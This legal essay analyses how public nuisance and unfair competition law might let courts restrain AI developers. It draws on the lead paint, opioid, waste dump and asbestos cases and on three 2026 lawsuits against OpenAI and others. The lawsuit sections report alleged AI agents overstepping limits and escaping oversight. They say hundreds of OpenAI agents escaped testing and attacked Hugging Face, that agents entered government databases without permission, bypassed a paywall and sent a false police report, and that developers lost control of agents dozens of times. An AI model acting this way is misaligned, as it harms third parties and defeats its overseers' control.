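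On causation, the companies pointed out that nobody had shown whose paint was on any particular wall. The court thought this irrelevant, because the companies had promoted lead paint in general as well as their own brands. Their trade association had arranged for two million leaflets recommending it and reported plans for 20 million labels on new windows and doors. But the court found no evidence that the companies had promoted lead paint for interiors after 1950, and none that their earlier advertising had influenced people who painted newer homes. It therefore limited the order to homes built before 1951 and told the trial judge to recalculate the sum. Each company was liable for the whole amount, since none had offered a workable way to divide it. *Historic court decision on lead-based paint in California court of appeals* (Neltner, 2017, later updated) reports that California's highest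 court refused to hear an appeal in February 2018.

The money was for abatement, so none of it would go to children whom lead had already harmed. It would pay for inspections, educating residents, and repairs such as replacing painted windows and stabilising the paint on walls. The sum therefore depends on the cost of preventing further harm, not on anyone's past losses. Evidence at the trial suggested that each dollar spent on preventing exposure to lead saves society between $17 and $220.

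An abatement order might suit some AI dangers. For example, a judge could make a developer pay to repair software flaws that its model had exposed. It is harder to imagine an equivalent of replacing lead-painted windows for a superintelligent system, because there is no agreed method of making one safe. The judge might only be able to order the developer to stop, and officials would then have to show that the danger justified stopping it before any harm had occurred. The lead-paint plaintiffs did not face that difficulty, because doctors were finding poisoned children every year.

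### Opioids in Oklahoma

Courts outside California have mostly refused to treat products as public nuisances. Zeman (2017), in *Lead Paint As A Public Nuisance In California*, writes that the California decision departed from appellate rulings in every other jurisdiction that had considered the issue. Oklahoma's highest court also refused in 2021.

Oklahoma had sued Johnson & Johnson, Purdue and Teva over their marketing of opioid painkillers. Purdue settled for $270 million and Teva for $85 million, but Johnson & Johnson went to trial. The state argued that the company had exaggerated the drugs' benefits and played down the danger of addiction. The trial judge ordered it to pay $465 million, enough to fund one year of a plan to fight opioid abuse through 21 government programmes. The state appealed, seeking 20 years of funding, about $9.3 billion.

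The state Supreme Court instead reversed the whole judgment, by five votes to one, and gave three reasons:

- **Public right.** Patients take painkillers individually, so the harm consists of many private injuries. The drugs also have a legitimate use in treating pain, unlike polluted water or diseased animals.
- **Control.** Johnson & Johnson could not control how doctors prescribed its drugs or how patients used them after it had sold them. It could not end the epidemic by paying for the state's programmes either.
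- **Endless liability.** A nuisance claim has no effective time limit, so a company could be liable decades after selling a product.

California's court had rejected versions of all three arguments. It had treated private homes as a public resource, ignored who now controlled the paint, and imposed liability for advertisements more than 60 years old by the time of trial.

The Oklahoma judgment was also unusually harsh on Johnson & Johnson. The company had sold only 3% of the state's prescription opioids, so its proportional share of the $465 million would have been about $14 million. The trial judge made it pay for the harm from every company's drugs and gave it no credit for the settlements with Purdue and Teva. AI developers have reason to worry about a similar outcome, because several companies contribute to most of the risks they create.

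Oklahoma's statute could have supported the state's claim. It covers unlawful acts that endanger the health or safety of others, or that "in any way" make people "insecure in life". The Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2021) reports that Justice Edmondson, the lone dissenter, thought the majority had read the statute too narrowly. But the majority relied on a century of Oklahoma decisions in which the nuisances involved either crimes or physical damage and offensive conditions on property. Those nuisances included a leaking oil pipeline, a hedge that blocked a street and a house with 40 cats.

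Some of the court's reasoning would not apply to an AI developer that trained a dangerous model in its own data centre, because the developer would still control the model, would not have sold it and could remove the danger by shutting it down. In these respects the model resembles explosives stored in a city more than a prescription drug. An Oklahoma judge could still object that the state's courts have never applied the doctrine to anything like an AI model.

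### The Ohio statute

Two Ohio counties, Lake and Trumbull, sued the pharmacy chains CVS, Walgreens and Walmart for filling opioid prescriptions without proper checks. A federal jury found that the chains had created a public nuisance, and the counties won a $650 million judgment. On appeal, a federal court asked the Ohio Supreme Court whether state law allowed such claims.

Ohio was once unusually open to public nuisance claims over products. In 2002 its highest court let Cincinnati sue gun manufacturers for public nuisance. The legislature responded by amending the state's product liability statute. In 2005 it abolished all product liability claims based on common law, the law judges make by deciding cases. The following year it added that product liability claims "also" include any public nuisance claim about the design, manufacture, marketing or sale of a product.

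The counties argued that the statute barred only claims for compensatory damages, while they were seeking abatement. Justice Deters (2024), writing for the majority in *In re National Prescription Opiate Litigation*, rejected this argument because the word "also" showed that the legislature had added nuisance claims as a separate category, regardless of the remedy sought. The decision could overturn the $650 million judgment, according to Smyth (2024) in *Ohio Supreme Court says counties can’t sue pharmacy chains*.

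The Ohio ruling is a weaker guide for other states than the Oklahoma one, because it depends on the wording of one statute. The statute would apply to AI only if an Ohio court decided that a model is a product. In that case, a developer might argue that it bars claims about training as well as sale, because it also mentions design and manufacture. Ohio also recognises what it calls an absolute public nuisance, which can consist of an abnormally dangerous condition that nobody can maintain safely, however much care they take. A plaintiff who won the argument about strict liability would therefore have proved much of the case for absolute nuisance.

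Nuisance claims have remained valuable despite losses in court. Every state has sued over opioids. After the Ohio ruling, the counties' lawyer put opioid settlements nationwide at nearly $60 billion, according to the ABA Journal's *Opioid suits can't be based on nuisance law in Ohio*. Companies settle partly because they cannot predict which view a court will take, and a single loss could cost them billions.

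### Whether judges should regulate industries

More broadly, Oklahoma's court objected that nuisance should deal with "discrete, localized problems", and that judges who extend it to whole industries take over the work of legislators. If opioid marketing is a nuisance, a sugar company might be liable for obesity, or a carmaker for air pollution. Businesses could not know in advance which lawful products might make them liable. In a 1993 asbestos case, a federal appeals court had warned that nuisance could "devour in one gulp the entire law of tort". In 2020, the American Law Institute's newer Restatement likewise excluded product claims from its section on public nuisance and left them to product liability law.

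The use of nuisance against the railway strike supports this objection. Judges used a doctrine meant for blocked roads to settle a national conflict between workers and employers. A judge who halted the training of frontier models would be making a decision at least as important, probably after hearing from only a few parties.

Kendrick replies that critics exaggerate these dangers. In Kendrick's account, public nuisance has long covered harmful products and rests on the principle, found throughout tort law, that people who create a risk owe duties to those they endanger. It is most useful when regulators have failed, because it lets officials act against a danger that legislators did not foresee or did nothing about. Congress, for example, heard about the danger of lead paint in 1910 but let the labelling bill die, and the federal ban came 68 years later.

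The history supports Kendrick only in part. Selling unsound meat was a nuisance, but unsound meat has no proper use, whereas painkillers and AI models do. Oklahoma's court noted that its earlier cases about selling goods had all involved illegal sales. Kendrick's argument about failed regulation is more persuasive, though it requires judges to decide whether a legislature has neglected a danger or chosen to tolerate it. The paint companies argued that California's legislature had made such a choice when it rejected a bill on lead hazards in 2001. The Court of Appeal disagreed, partly because the legislature had passed a different law against lead hazards in homes at about the same time.

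Legislators can also overrule the judges, as Ohio's did after the gun case. In California, nothing that a statute expressly authorises can be a nuisance, but complying with existing rules is not a defence. The state's highest court held in 1966 that a city could treat a building as a nuisance even though the building had met every legal requirement when it was built 36 years earlier. A law that merely required AI developers to publish safety plans would therefore not protect them from a nuisance claim there. They would need a statute that clearly permitted the dangerous activity.

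## The 2026 lawsuits asking courts to restrain AI developers

Two state attorneys general sued OpenAI for public nuisance in 2026, Florida's in June and California's in November. A few days before California sued, four nonprofits sued OpenAI and four other developers under a California law on unfair business practices. As far as is publicly known, no court had ruled by early December 2026 on whether any of the allegations were true.

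| | Florida v. OpenAI | Irreplaceable Education Fund v. Anthropic and others | California v. OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filed | June 1, 2026, in Highlands County, Florida | November 12, 2026, in San Francisco | November 16, 2026, in San Francisco |
| Plaintiff | Attorney General James Uthmeier | Four nonprofits | Attorney General Rob Bonta |
| Defendants | OpenAI companies and Sam Altman | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX | OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group |
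| Legal basis | Ten claims, including product liability and public nuisance | Unfair Competition Law | Public nuisance and Unfair Competition Law |
| Order sought | Damages, penalties and limits on how OpenAI sells ChatGPT; since September, also a halt to new models without outside safeguards | Injunction | Abatement, injunction and civil penalties |

### Florida's complaint about ChatGPT

In his *Complaint* (2026), Florida Attorney General Uthmeier accuses OpenAI and Altman of selling ChatGPT as safe when they knew it was dangerous. He alleges that the chatbot helped mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves, made teenagers dependent on it and dulled its users' thinking. He also alleges that OpenAI collects personal data from children under 13 without their parents' consent, and that tens of thousands of children that young use ChatGPT in Florida.

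Four of the ten claims rely on the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, a consumer protection statute. The others are for negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraud and public nuisance. All except the fraud claim name Altman personally as well as the OpenAI companies. Uthmeier alleges that Altman pushed out GPT-4o, a 2024 model, without enough safety review.

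The claims for defective design and failure to warn use a different kind of strict liability from the one that applies to blasting. They require a defective product, so Uthmeier has to persuade a state court to treat ChatGPT as a product, as the federal court did with Character Technologies' chatbots.

In the design claim, Uthmeier argues that ChatGPT's dangers outweigh its benefits, and he includes human extinction among the dangers that OpenAI and Altman knew about. This is a weak use of their warnings because they were mostly about future systems. OpenAI can answer that a jury has to judge the ChatGPT that Floridians use, not its successors. Uthmeier moves straight on from extinction to dangers he describes as more immediate, such as advice on self-harm.

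The nuisance claim has the weakness that defeated Oklahoma's opioid case, since it mostly concerns what ChatGPT told individual users. The allegation about shootings is stronger in one respect, because shootings harm people who never chose to talk to a chatbot. After Uthmeier began investigating the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given factual information available from public sources and "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity", in a statement quoted in WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*. In court this would partly be an argument about causation, because the gunman could have found the same facts without ChatGPT.

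In June, Uthmeier asked the court for damages, penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and permanent orders against deceptive marketing and against collecting young children's data without consent. He did not ask it to stop OpenAI from building new models. When he announced the suit, he said OpenAI should pay "by opening up their checkbook" and add parental controls, according to Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence*. He had also opened a criminal investigation of the company in April.

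OpenAI moved the case to federal court, where it went to Judge Aileen Cannon, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reports that the federal court returned it in September for lack of jurisdiction. Florida's lawyers had prepared for this by disclaiming any federal claim in the complaint and citing the federal children's privacy law only to help show that OpenAI's conduct was unfair under Florida law.

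### Florida's attempt to halt new models

On September 28, 2026, within weeks of the case's return to state court, Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction, which would last until the court decided the case. He wanted the court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also wanted to stop the chatbot from using first-person language and prolonging conversations to keep people engaged.

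Florida's lawyers cited incidents that had occurred since June: the attack on Hugging Face, another on the coding service RubyGems, attempts to hack US government websites, and an agent's unauthorised access to an Australian health statistics portal. They wrote that only "the grace of the Almighty" had kept one of OpenAI's agents from compromising a water supply or shutting down a power grid.

They also called OpenAI "the greatest public nuisance ever created by the hand of man", as quoted in Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026), which reposts an Ars Technica report. Although the headline mentions extinction, the quoted passages describe the ruin of civilisation and an irreversible loss of control, not the death of every human. These passages still bring the nuisance claim closer to the traditional doctrine, because a failed power grid,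 like a poisoned river, harms a whole community at once.

The incidents so far have been much less serious than that. Florida's lawyers relied on a news report that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases of problematic behaviour by models. Most of the cases investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world harm, according to *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026).

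Florida's lawyers also argued that OpenAI had in effect already agreed to the order. They wrote that the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast", as Odysseus had his sailors do to keep him from steering towards the Sirens. They cited an OpenAI essay, *An Alien Mind*, and an open letter from 1,300 people who work in the AI industry, both of which call for enforced slowdowns in frontier development if necessary. They also quoted Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September, as seeing a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

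This argument proves less than it seems to, because a company can want a law that slows every developer and still oppose an order that slows only itself while its rivals carry on. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, hinted at this when he told Axios that the company would work with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". After such statements, though, OpenAI would find it hard to tell the court that the danger is imaginary.

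OpenAI had also just paused training on its most capable models, saying it would resume only with more safeguards. A judge might therefore see less need for an order. But OpenAI would decide for itself when those safeguards were good enough, and Uthmeier wants an outsider to approve them.

The motion goes well beyond the June complaint, and courts are reluctant to grant orders that a plaintiff's complaint does not support. Uthmeier could amend the complaint, or point out that he had already asked the court in it to "halt the threat of future harm" from the nuisance. Geography is another obstacle. Uthmeier said in the complaint that he aimed to stop OpenAI's practices "in the State of Florida", but the company is based in San Francisco and need not train anything in Florida. A judge in Highlands County who stopped the training would be deciding which models people in every other state could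 use.

The judge would also have to say what counts as an adequate guardrail. No outsider could yet honestly approve the safeguards for a superintelligent system, so the order would in effect ban such a system. The court appears not to have ruled on the motion by early December 2026.

### How the Unfair Competition Law works

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice", whether or not it involves competition between businesses. Because the law covers "unlawful" acts, a business that breaks almost any other law also commits unfair competition. A private plaintiff can then sue under the Unfair Competition Law, even if only the government can enforce the other law directly.

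In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), a company accused a supermarket chain of selling cigarettes to children. California's penal code made such sales a crime but did not let private parties sue over them. The California Supreme Court still allowed the company to sue under the Unfair Competition Law.

A plaintiff can also challenge a practice as unfair without showing that the business broke another law. California's courts have not agreed on a test for unfairness to consumers. Some weigh the harm a practice does against its usefulness, while others look for a conflict with a policy the legislature has adopted.

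Private plaintiffs cannot recover damages under the statute, but they can seek the return of money the defendant took from them, or an injunction against anyone who "engages, has engaged, or proposes to engage" in unfair competition. A court can therefore act before the practice begins.

The company that sued the supermarkets had not lost anything. Some lawyers exploited this ability to sue without a loss by demanding settlements from small businesses, such as car repair shops, over trivial violations. In 2004 California's voters responded by passing Proposition 64, which tightened the statute's rule on standing, the stake a person must have in a dispute before a court will hear the claim. A private plaintiff must now have "lost money or property as a result of the unfair competition".

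The loss can be small. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), people had bought locks labeled "Made in U.S.A." although some parts came from abroad. California's highest court held that they had lost money if they would not have bought the locks without the label.

Fear of extinction does not meet this test, because a frightened person has not lost any money. Someone who built a bunker could show an expense, but a court might well attribute it to the owner's choice rather than to anything a developer did.

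Nonprofits can show lost money more easily. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), a doctors' association had spent at least 200 hours of staff time helping its members deal with an insurer's policy. California's highest court held that this could count as lost money, because the association would otherwise have used its paid staff for something else. Time spent preparing the lawsuit does not count.

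### The nonprofits' case against five developers

The plaintiffs in the November 12 suit are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the consumer group Public Citizen, the child safety group Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Their lawyers include Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* opens with the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. The plaintiffs allege that agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, got into an Australian government healthcare database without permission, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote count data.

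The nonprofits write that "Defendants must be stopped." They allege that the five developers do not fully understand their own systems, cannot reliably control them and have no realistic plan to prevent further harm. They add that today's systems are the least capable the companies will ever have.

Much of the plaintiffs' evidence comes from the defendants. They quote Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" and Elon Musk's comparison of AI to "summoning the demon". They cite Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future will go very badly, and Anthropic's warning to investors about whether insurers could cover a catastrophe. They also cite a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity" and Mark Zuckerberg's remark that humanity needs to keep control of superintelligence.

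A plaintiff can generally use a defendant's own statements against it, so these quotations are valuable, though some are more valuable than others. Musk made the remark about the demon in 2014. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was founded, Altman wrote in a blog post that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity. Neither man was describing a system that his company had built. A judge might also doubt that Altman's remark about the end of the world was serious, since he added that "there will be great companies created" in the meantime.

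The nonprofits overstate some of this evidence. They say the defendants put "terrifying and intolerably high odds" on outcomes that include the death of every human being. But the only figure they give near the start of their complaint is Amodei's 25%, which is not an estimate of extinction.

To prove an unlawful practice, the nonprofits must identify a law that the developers broke. They allege that AI systems are already "autonomously breaking the law", so computer crime statutes are obvious candidates. But California's main computer crime statute generally punishes people who "knowingly" access a computer without permission, and a developer could answer that nobody at the company knew what its agents were doing. The nonprofits could also use public nuisance, which is a crime in California. If they borrow it through the Unfair Competition Law, they might avoid the special-injury rule and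 have to show only that they lost some money.

The nonprofits could try to meet the standing rule by pointing to diverted staff time, as the doctors' association did. Public Citizen works on many consumer issues, so it could plausibly show that AI incidents had taken staff away from other work. The Alliance for Secure AI would find this harder because it exists to warn about AI. It would probably have spent its money on AI issues anyway, so the developers could argue that it had diverted nothing. Only one plaintiff needs standing for the case to continue.

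The loss must also result from what each developer did. The incidents listed first in the complaint all involved OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. If Public Citizen's staff spent a month dealing with those incidents, Meta could argue that it caused none of that work. Hugging Face would have a much simpler claim against OpenAI, since it presumably spent money dealing with the attack, but it has no such claim against the other four developers.

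Suing five developers at once partly answers Pusateri's complaint about singling out one company. An order against all five would stop each from using the others as an excuse, but it would not bind developers in China.

Defendants in California generally have 30 days after receiving a complaint to respond, so the five companies' formal answers were not yet due in early December. Anthropic had already given its view of its own incidents in October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. It called their impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension helps Anthropic argue that an injunction is no longer necessary. It also suggests that a precaution was available all along, which would help a plaintiff who had to prove carelessness.

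### California's case about unsafe testing

California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is mainly about how OpenAI tests its models before releasing them. Bonta did not have to show that anyone had lost money, because Proposition 64 imposes that requirement only on private plaintiffs.

Bonta alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days in July 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, put the number of agents at about 700 in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), which supports his claim about the scale of the attack.

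The argument in court will be about fault. Bonta alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out safeguards it uses in its public models, tested the agents in an environment it had not properly secured, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped. OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. Bonta says the company was meanwhile assuring the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight.

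Bonta lists other targets since then, including databases of widely used code, public information websites, foreign government health databases and OpenAI's own internal systems. He also says OpenAI has admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). The two counts may use different definitions, but the gap somewhat supports Bonta's complaint that OpenAI has refused to tell investigators about every incident.

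He dismisses talk of rogue AI as "science fiction fantasies" and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". This makes the case easier to prove, because the judge would only have to decide whether OpenAI should have isolated its tests better and watched them more closely, not whether anyone can control a superintelligent system. Failing to take those precautions is like leaving the Anna C without an attendant.

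The case also suits California's public nuisance law in several ways. OpenAI was running the agents itself, so it cannot blame a customer, as Johnson & Johnson could blame doctors and patients in Oklahoma. Bonta says OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, which would help prove that it knew of the danger. OpenAI's best argument may be that an attack on Hugging Face injured one company, not the public. Bonta answers that any service that relies on a computer system or the internet could be attacked next. In the lead paint case, a California court treated private housing as a shared community resource, and it might well treat the internet the same way.

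OpenAI has called the break-in a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). As of early December, OpenAI's formal answer was not yet due, and neither were the answers in the nonprofits' case. OpenAI may well argue that it has since improved its safeguards, and the judge would then have to decide whether it had done enough.

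The penalties could be trivial or enormous, because judges have some freedom in how they count violations. The Unfair Competition Law allows public officials to seek up to $2,500 for each violation. If each of the 80 losses of control were one violation, OpenAI would owe at most $200,000. But in 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, based on hundreds of thousands of misleading communications. If the judge counted each Californian who read a misleading assurance about OpenAI's safety, the total could run to billions of dollars. Bonta's deception claim may therefore bring in much more money than his endangerment claim.

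### Harm done and harm feared

Judges usually try to match an injunction to the wrong that the plaintiff has proved. Of the three cases, Bonta's makes this easiest. He alleges that agents have already escaped from OpenAI's tests, and he fears that others will escape and do more damage. An order to isolate and monitor the tests would address both the alleged wrong and the feared harm. He also quotes Christiano's sentence about irreversible loss of control, attributing it to current and former employees of OpenAI, where Christiano used to work, but the case does not depend on the quotation.

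Florida alleges the gravest injuries, including several deaths, but they have little to do with its request to halt new models. If ChatGPT encouraged a teenager's suicide, a judge could order age checks, warnings or changes to how the chatbot talks about self-harm without making OpenAI stop training. The Hugging Face attack is more relevant to the request, but it too might justify only safer testing. To get a halt, Uthmeier has to rely on what future models might do, but most of his June complaint is about alleged harm from ChatGPT.

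The nonprofits rely most heavily on harm that has not happened. They use the incidents mainly to show that developers cannot reliably control their models, and the staff time only to establish standing to sue. Without the warnings from Altman, Amodei and the others, they could reasonably argue for safer testing at OpenAI and Anthropic, but would give a court little reason to stop work at Google, Meta or SpaceX.

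Bonta's narrower case therefore has a better chance of success, but winning it would do less to reduce the risk of extinction. OpenAI could obey an order to isolate its tests and still train and release a far more dangerous model. The nonprofits want to prevent that, but they would have to persuade a judge to stop some of the world's largest companies because of a catastrophe that has never occurred.

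## Stopping a danger that has never yet caused the harm

No court has stopped an activity because it might cause human extinction, but judges have closed a chemical dump before the disaster its neighbours feared could happen, and stopped mining that might have caused a hillside to collapse onto a train. Lawyers call these orders preventive injunctions. They enforce what Calabresi and Melamed called a property rule, because the defendant has to stop and can't choose to continue and pay damages later. The plaintiffs in the 2026 AI lawsuits want preventive injunctions.

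### Why courts rarely act on risk alone

Judges routinely issue some kinds of preventive orders. In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), Johnson, a law professor, gives two examples. Judges can grant restraining orders in domestic violence cases before anyone has been hurt, and they can order an employee not to take trade secrets to a rival. Outside such areas, judges seldom stop conduct just because it is too risky. Johnson suggests two reasons for this.

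One reason is that the judge has to predict the injury. When homeowners sue to stop an airport from extending its hours, everyone knows the planes will be noisy, and the judge only has to decide whether the homeowners have a right to quiet. In a case about risk, nobody knows whether the injury will happen. The other reason is that such cases rarely arise. A pedestrian who fears careless drivers doesn't know which one to sue, and someone whose drunken neighbour fires guns in the front yard can call the police instead of suing. Frontier AI is unusual because the plaintiffs know which few companies to sue and no US regulator licenses the training.

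The most useful precedent for a plaintiff is *Harris Stanley Coal v. Chesapeake & Ohio Railway* (1946). A coal company in the Kentucky mountains was removing the pillars that held up its mine, and a railway feared that this would cause landslides on its track. Equal numbers of experts supported each side. The trial judge refused to stop the mining, because a landslide would kill people only if it coincided with a train. The appeals court reversed. It accepted that the odds were against such an accident, but wrote that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". No judge could apply that sentence literally, since running a railway also puts lives at risk. Still, the case shows that a court can stop an activity to prevent a deadly accident that will probably never happen.

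### What "likely" does to a 1% chance

A plaintiff who cannot wait for a trial can ask for a preliminary injunction, which lasts until the trial is over and so may last for years. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), environmental groups sued to limit the US Navy's use of sonar off California because the sonar could injure whales. The Supreme Court said that a plaintiff must show that they are likely to win the case, that they are likely to suffer irreparable harm before it is decided, that the balance of hardships favours them, and that the order would be in the public interest. A lower court had required only a "possibility" of irreparable harm, which the Supreme Court called too lenient.

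Extinction is irreparable, and it outweighs almost any hardship to a developer. But if "likely" means more probable than not, a 1% chance of extinction fails the test, even though a 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Under the same test, a judge could stop a builder who has a 60% chance of demolishing a historic house.

A plaintiff could try to avoid this result by arguing that the harm is the exposure to danger, which is already happening. But most courts do not count risk as a harm, as the debate over Finkelstein's theory showed. The plaintiff could also rely on a more flexible test that some federal courts used before *Winter*, which required only "serious questions" about the merits if the hardships tipped "sharply" towards the plaintiff. Courts in parts of the country still use that test, but the plaintiff must now also show that irreparable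 harm is likely.

State courts set their own tests. California judges weigh both the plaintiff's chance of winning and the harm each side would suffer while waiting for trial, and a very strong showing on one can make up for a weaker showing on the other. A plaintiff who fears an enormous but improbable harm is therefore better off in California's courts than in federal court.

### A chemical dump above a coal mine

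Plaintiffs can also ask for a permanent injunction after a full trial. The villagers of Wilsonville, Illinois, won one against SCA Services, which had begun burying toxic waste in 1977 on a 130-acre site mostly inside the village. The waste included cyanide, arsenic, mercury and PCBs, chemicals that damage nerves and may cause cancer. The company put most of it in steel drums and buried the drums in seven trenches.

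The site lay above an abandoned coal mine, and the villagers' experts predicted that the ground would sink and crack, letting the chemicals escape into the groundwater. One expert poured green dye into a crack in a nearby field, and within 25 minutes it came out in a trench about ten feet away. Another thought that the chemicals would mix and explode or catch fire, although he could not write down the exact reaction. The company's experts disputed all of this. After a 104-day trial, the judge ordered the company to close the site and to dig up and remove the waste.

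In *The Village of Wilsonville et al. v. SCA Services, Inc* (1981), the Supreme Court of Illinois upheld that order. The company argued that a court could act against a future nuisance only if there was a "dangerous probability" of injury. The judges agreed, but they found that injury was highly probable and said that a court need not wait for it to happen. They gave little weight to the state environmental agency's permits, including 185 for individual deliveries, because the agency had relied on the company's own inaccurate data. A court could likewise give little weight to an official safety review that relied on an AI developer's own tests.

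A plaintiff suing over AI extinction risk would have a harder case. Fumes and spills from the dump were already bothering the villagers, so the court was dealing with an existing nuisance that was likely to get worse. The experts also understood how water moves through cracked ground, and nobody understands superintelligent systems that well.

"Highly probable" is an even stricter test than "likely". Justice Ryan agreed with the result in Wilsonville but thought the test too rigid. Ryan thought the more severe the harm would be, the lower the probability a plaintiff should have to show.

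### Asbestos in Lake Superior

A federal appeals court had already acted on a danger that it could not call probable. The Reserve Mining Company processed taconite, a low-grade iron ore, at Silver Bay, Minnesota, and dumped the waste rock into Lake Superior. In 1973 a lawsuit over water pollution became one about public health, because asbestos-like fibres from the rock were reaching the drinking water of Duluth and other towns. According to *Reserve Mining Company v. United States*, Judge Miles Lord heard more than 100 witnesses over 139 days, and in April 1974 he ordered the plant to close.

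In the memorandum in *United States v. Reserve Mining Company*, Judge Lord thought the hazard serious but its extent "impossible to accurately quantify". A significant increase in asbestos diseases takes 15 to 20 years to appear, so the absence of extra deaths in Duluth proved little.

In *Reserve Mining Co. v. EPA* (1975), the Eighth Circuit could not say that harm was more likely than not, but it held that the potential threat to health was serious enough for a court to order the company to end the pollution. It did not uphold the order to close the plant immediately. The danger was neither "imminent" nor "certain", according to Resources' *Compromise on taconite*, and the plant produced 12% of the country's iron ore. The court gave the company time to move its waste to a site on land, and the company did so in 1980.

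The judges could rely on a federal pollution statute that covered discharges "endangering" health, which they read as including potential harm. No similar federal statute covers AI. The compromise also depended on the danger being gradual. Asbestos does its damage over years of exposure, so a few more years of dumping added some risk but would not have killed everyone. A judge could give an AI developer a similar timetable, perhaps allowing training to continue while outsiders set up safety checks, but this would offer no protection if a single training run might be fatal.

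### Letting gravity lower the required probability

Both cases support the idea that a plaintiff should have to show a lower probability as the harm grows. Judge Posner, who wrote the tank car opinion, turned this idea into a formula in *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986). A judge should grant a preliminary injunction if P × Hp is greater than (1 − P) × Hd, where P is the plaintiff's chance of winning at trial, Hp is the harm to the plaintiff if the judge wrongly refuses the injunction, and Hd is the harm to the defendant if the judge wrongly grants it.

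A similar calculation can use the chance of disaster itself. Suppose that halting a developer for a year would cost $1 trillion and that extinction would cost $80 quadrillion, the figure used earlier. The halt is worth ordering if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 80,000. A halt that removed a 1% risk would be worth 800 times its cost. But a court has to estimate how much of the risk its order would remove. If stopping one company for a year removed only a thousandth of that 1%, the reduction would be 1 in 100,000, and the halt would be worth $800 billion, slightly less than its cost.

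Johnson doubts that such calculations can decide a case, and gives the example of particle colliders, which smash tiny particles together and which a few people feared could destroy the Earth. If extinction is an infinite loss, even a one in a trillion chance of it is an infinite expected loss and would justify any precaution, however expensive, but if the chance is exactly zero, the expected loss is zero. Two physicists who studied a new collider had written that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever", which could mean either a tiny chance or none.

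Even with a finite price on extinction, changing the other assumptions can reverse the result. Posner had studied an older collider on Long Island, assuming a one in ten million chance of disaster in each of ten years and a loss of $500 trillion, which gives an expected loss of $500 million. The collider's benefits of $2.1 billion exceeded its other costs by only $400 million, so Posner found a net loss of $100 million. Johnson raised the benefits to $3 billion, lowered the value of a life from $50,000 to $35,000, and got a net gain of $1.1 billion.

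The criticism is right about close cases. It is weaker when the estimated danger is hundreds of times the threshold, because modest changes to the figures will not reverse the result. The more serious problem is that anybody can invent a story in which a new machine kills everyone, so a judge who multiplies the probability of harm by its size before checking the evidence will end up stopping every new machine.

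### The suits against the Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider is a 27-kilometre ring beneath the French-Swiss border that belongs to CERN, the European nuclear research organisation. Before it reached full power, a few scientists worried that it might create a tiny black hole that would grow and swallow the Earth. Most physicists thought any such black hole would evaporate at once.

Two people sued in Hawaii in March 2008. The law blog Conflict of Laws describes them as a retired radiation safety officer and a Spanish science writer. They feared that the collider might make black holes, a "strangelet" (a lump of exotic matter that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself), or a magnetic particle that would set off a different runaway reaction. They relied on a statute that requires US agencies to study the environmental effects of major federal actions, so a win would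 only have forced the agencies to write a study.

In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), the judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii decided the case without ruling on the physics. The judge found that the United States had paid $531 million toward CERN's collider, less than a tenth of the cost, and had no vote on CERN's council, which was too little involvement for a major federal action. The judge accepted that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but thought it belonged in politics.

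The appeal also failed. The Ninth Circuit held in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010) that a speculative fear of future harm did not entitle anyone to sue. It added that CERN was not properly before the court and that the US government could not have stopped the collider. Physicists including two Nobel laureates had made the same point about US funding in a brief described in the Atlantic Legal Foundation's *Amicus Brief Summary* (2009). Someone who sued an AI developer directly would avoid this last problem, because the developer can stop its own training.

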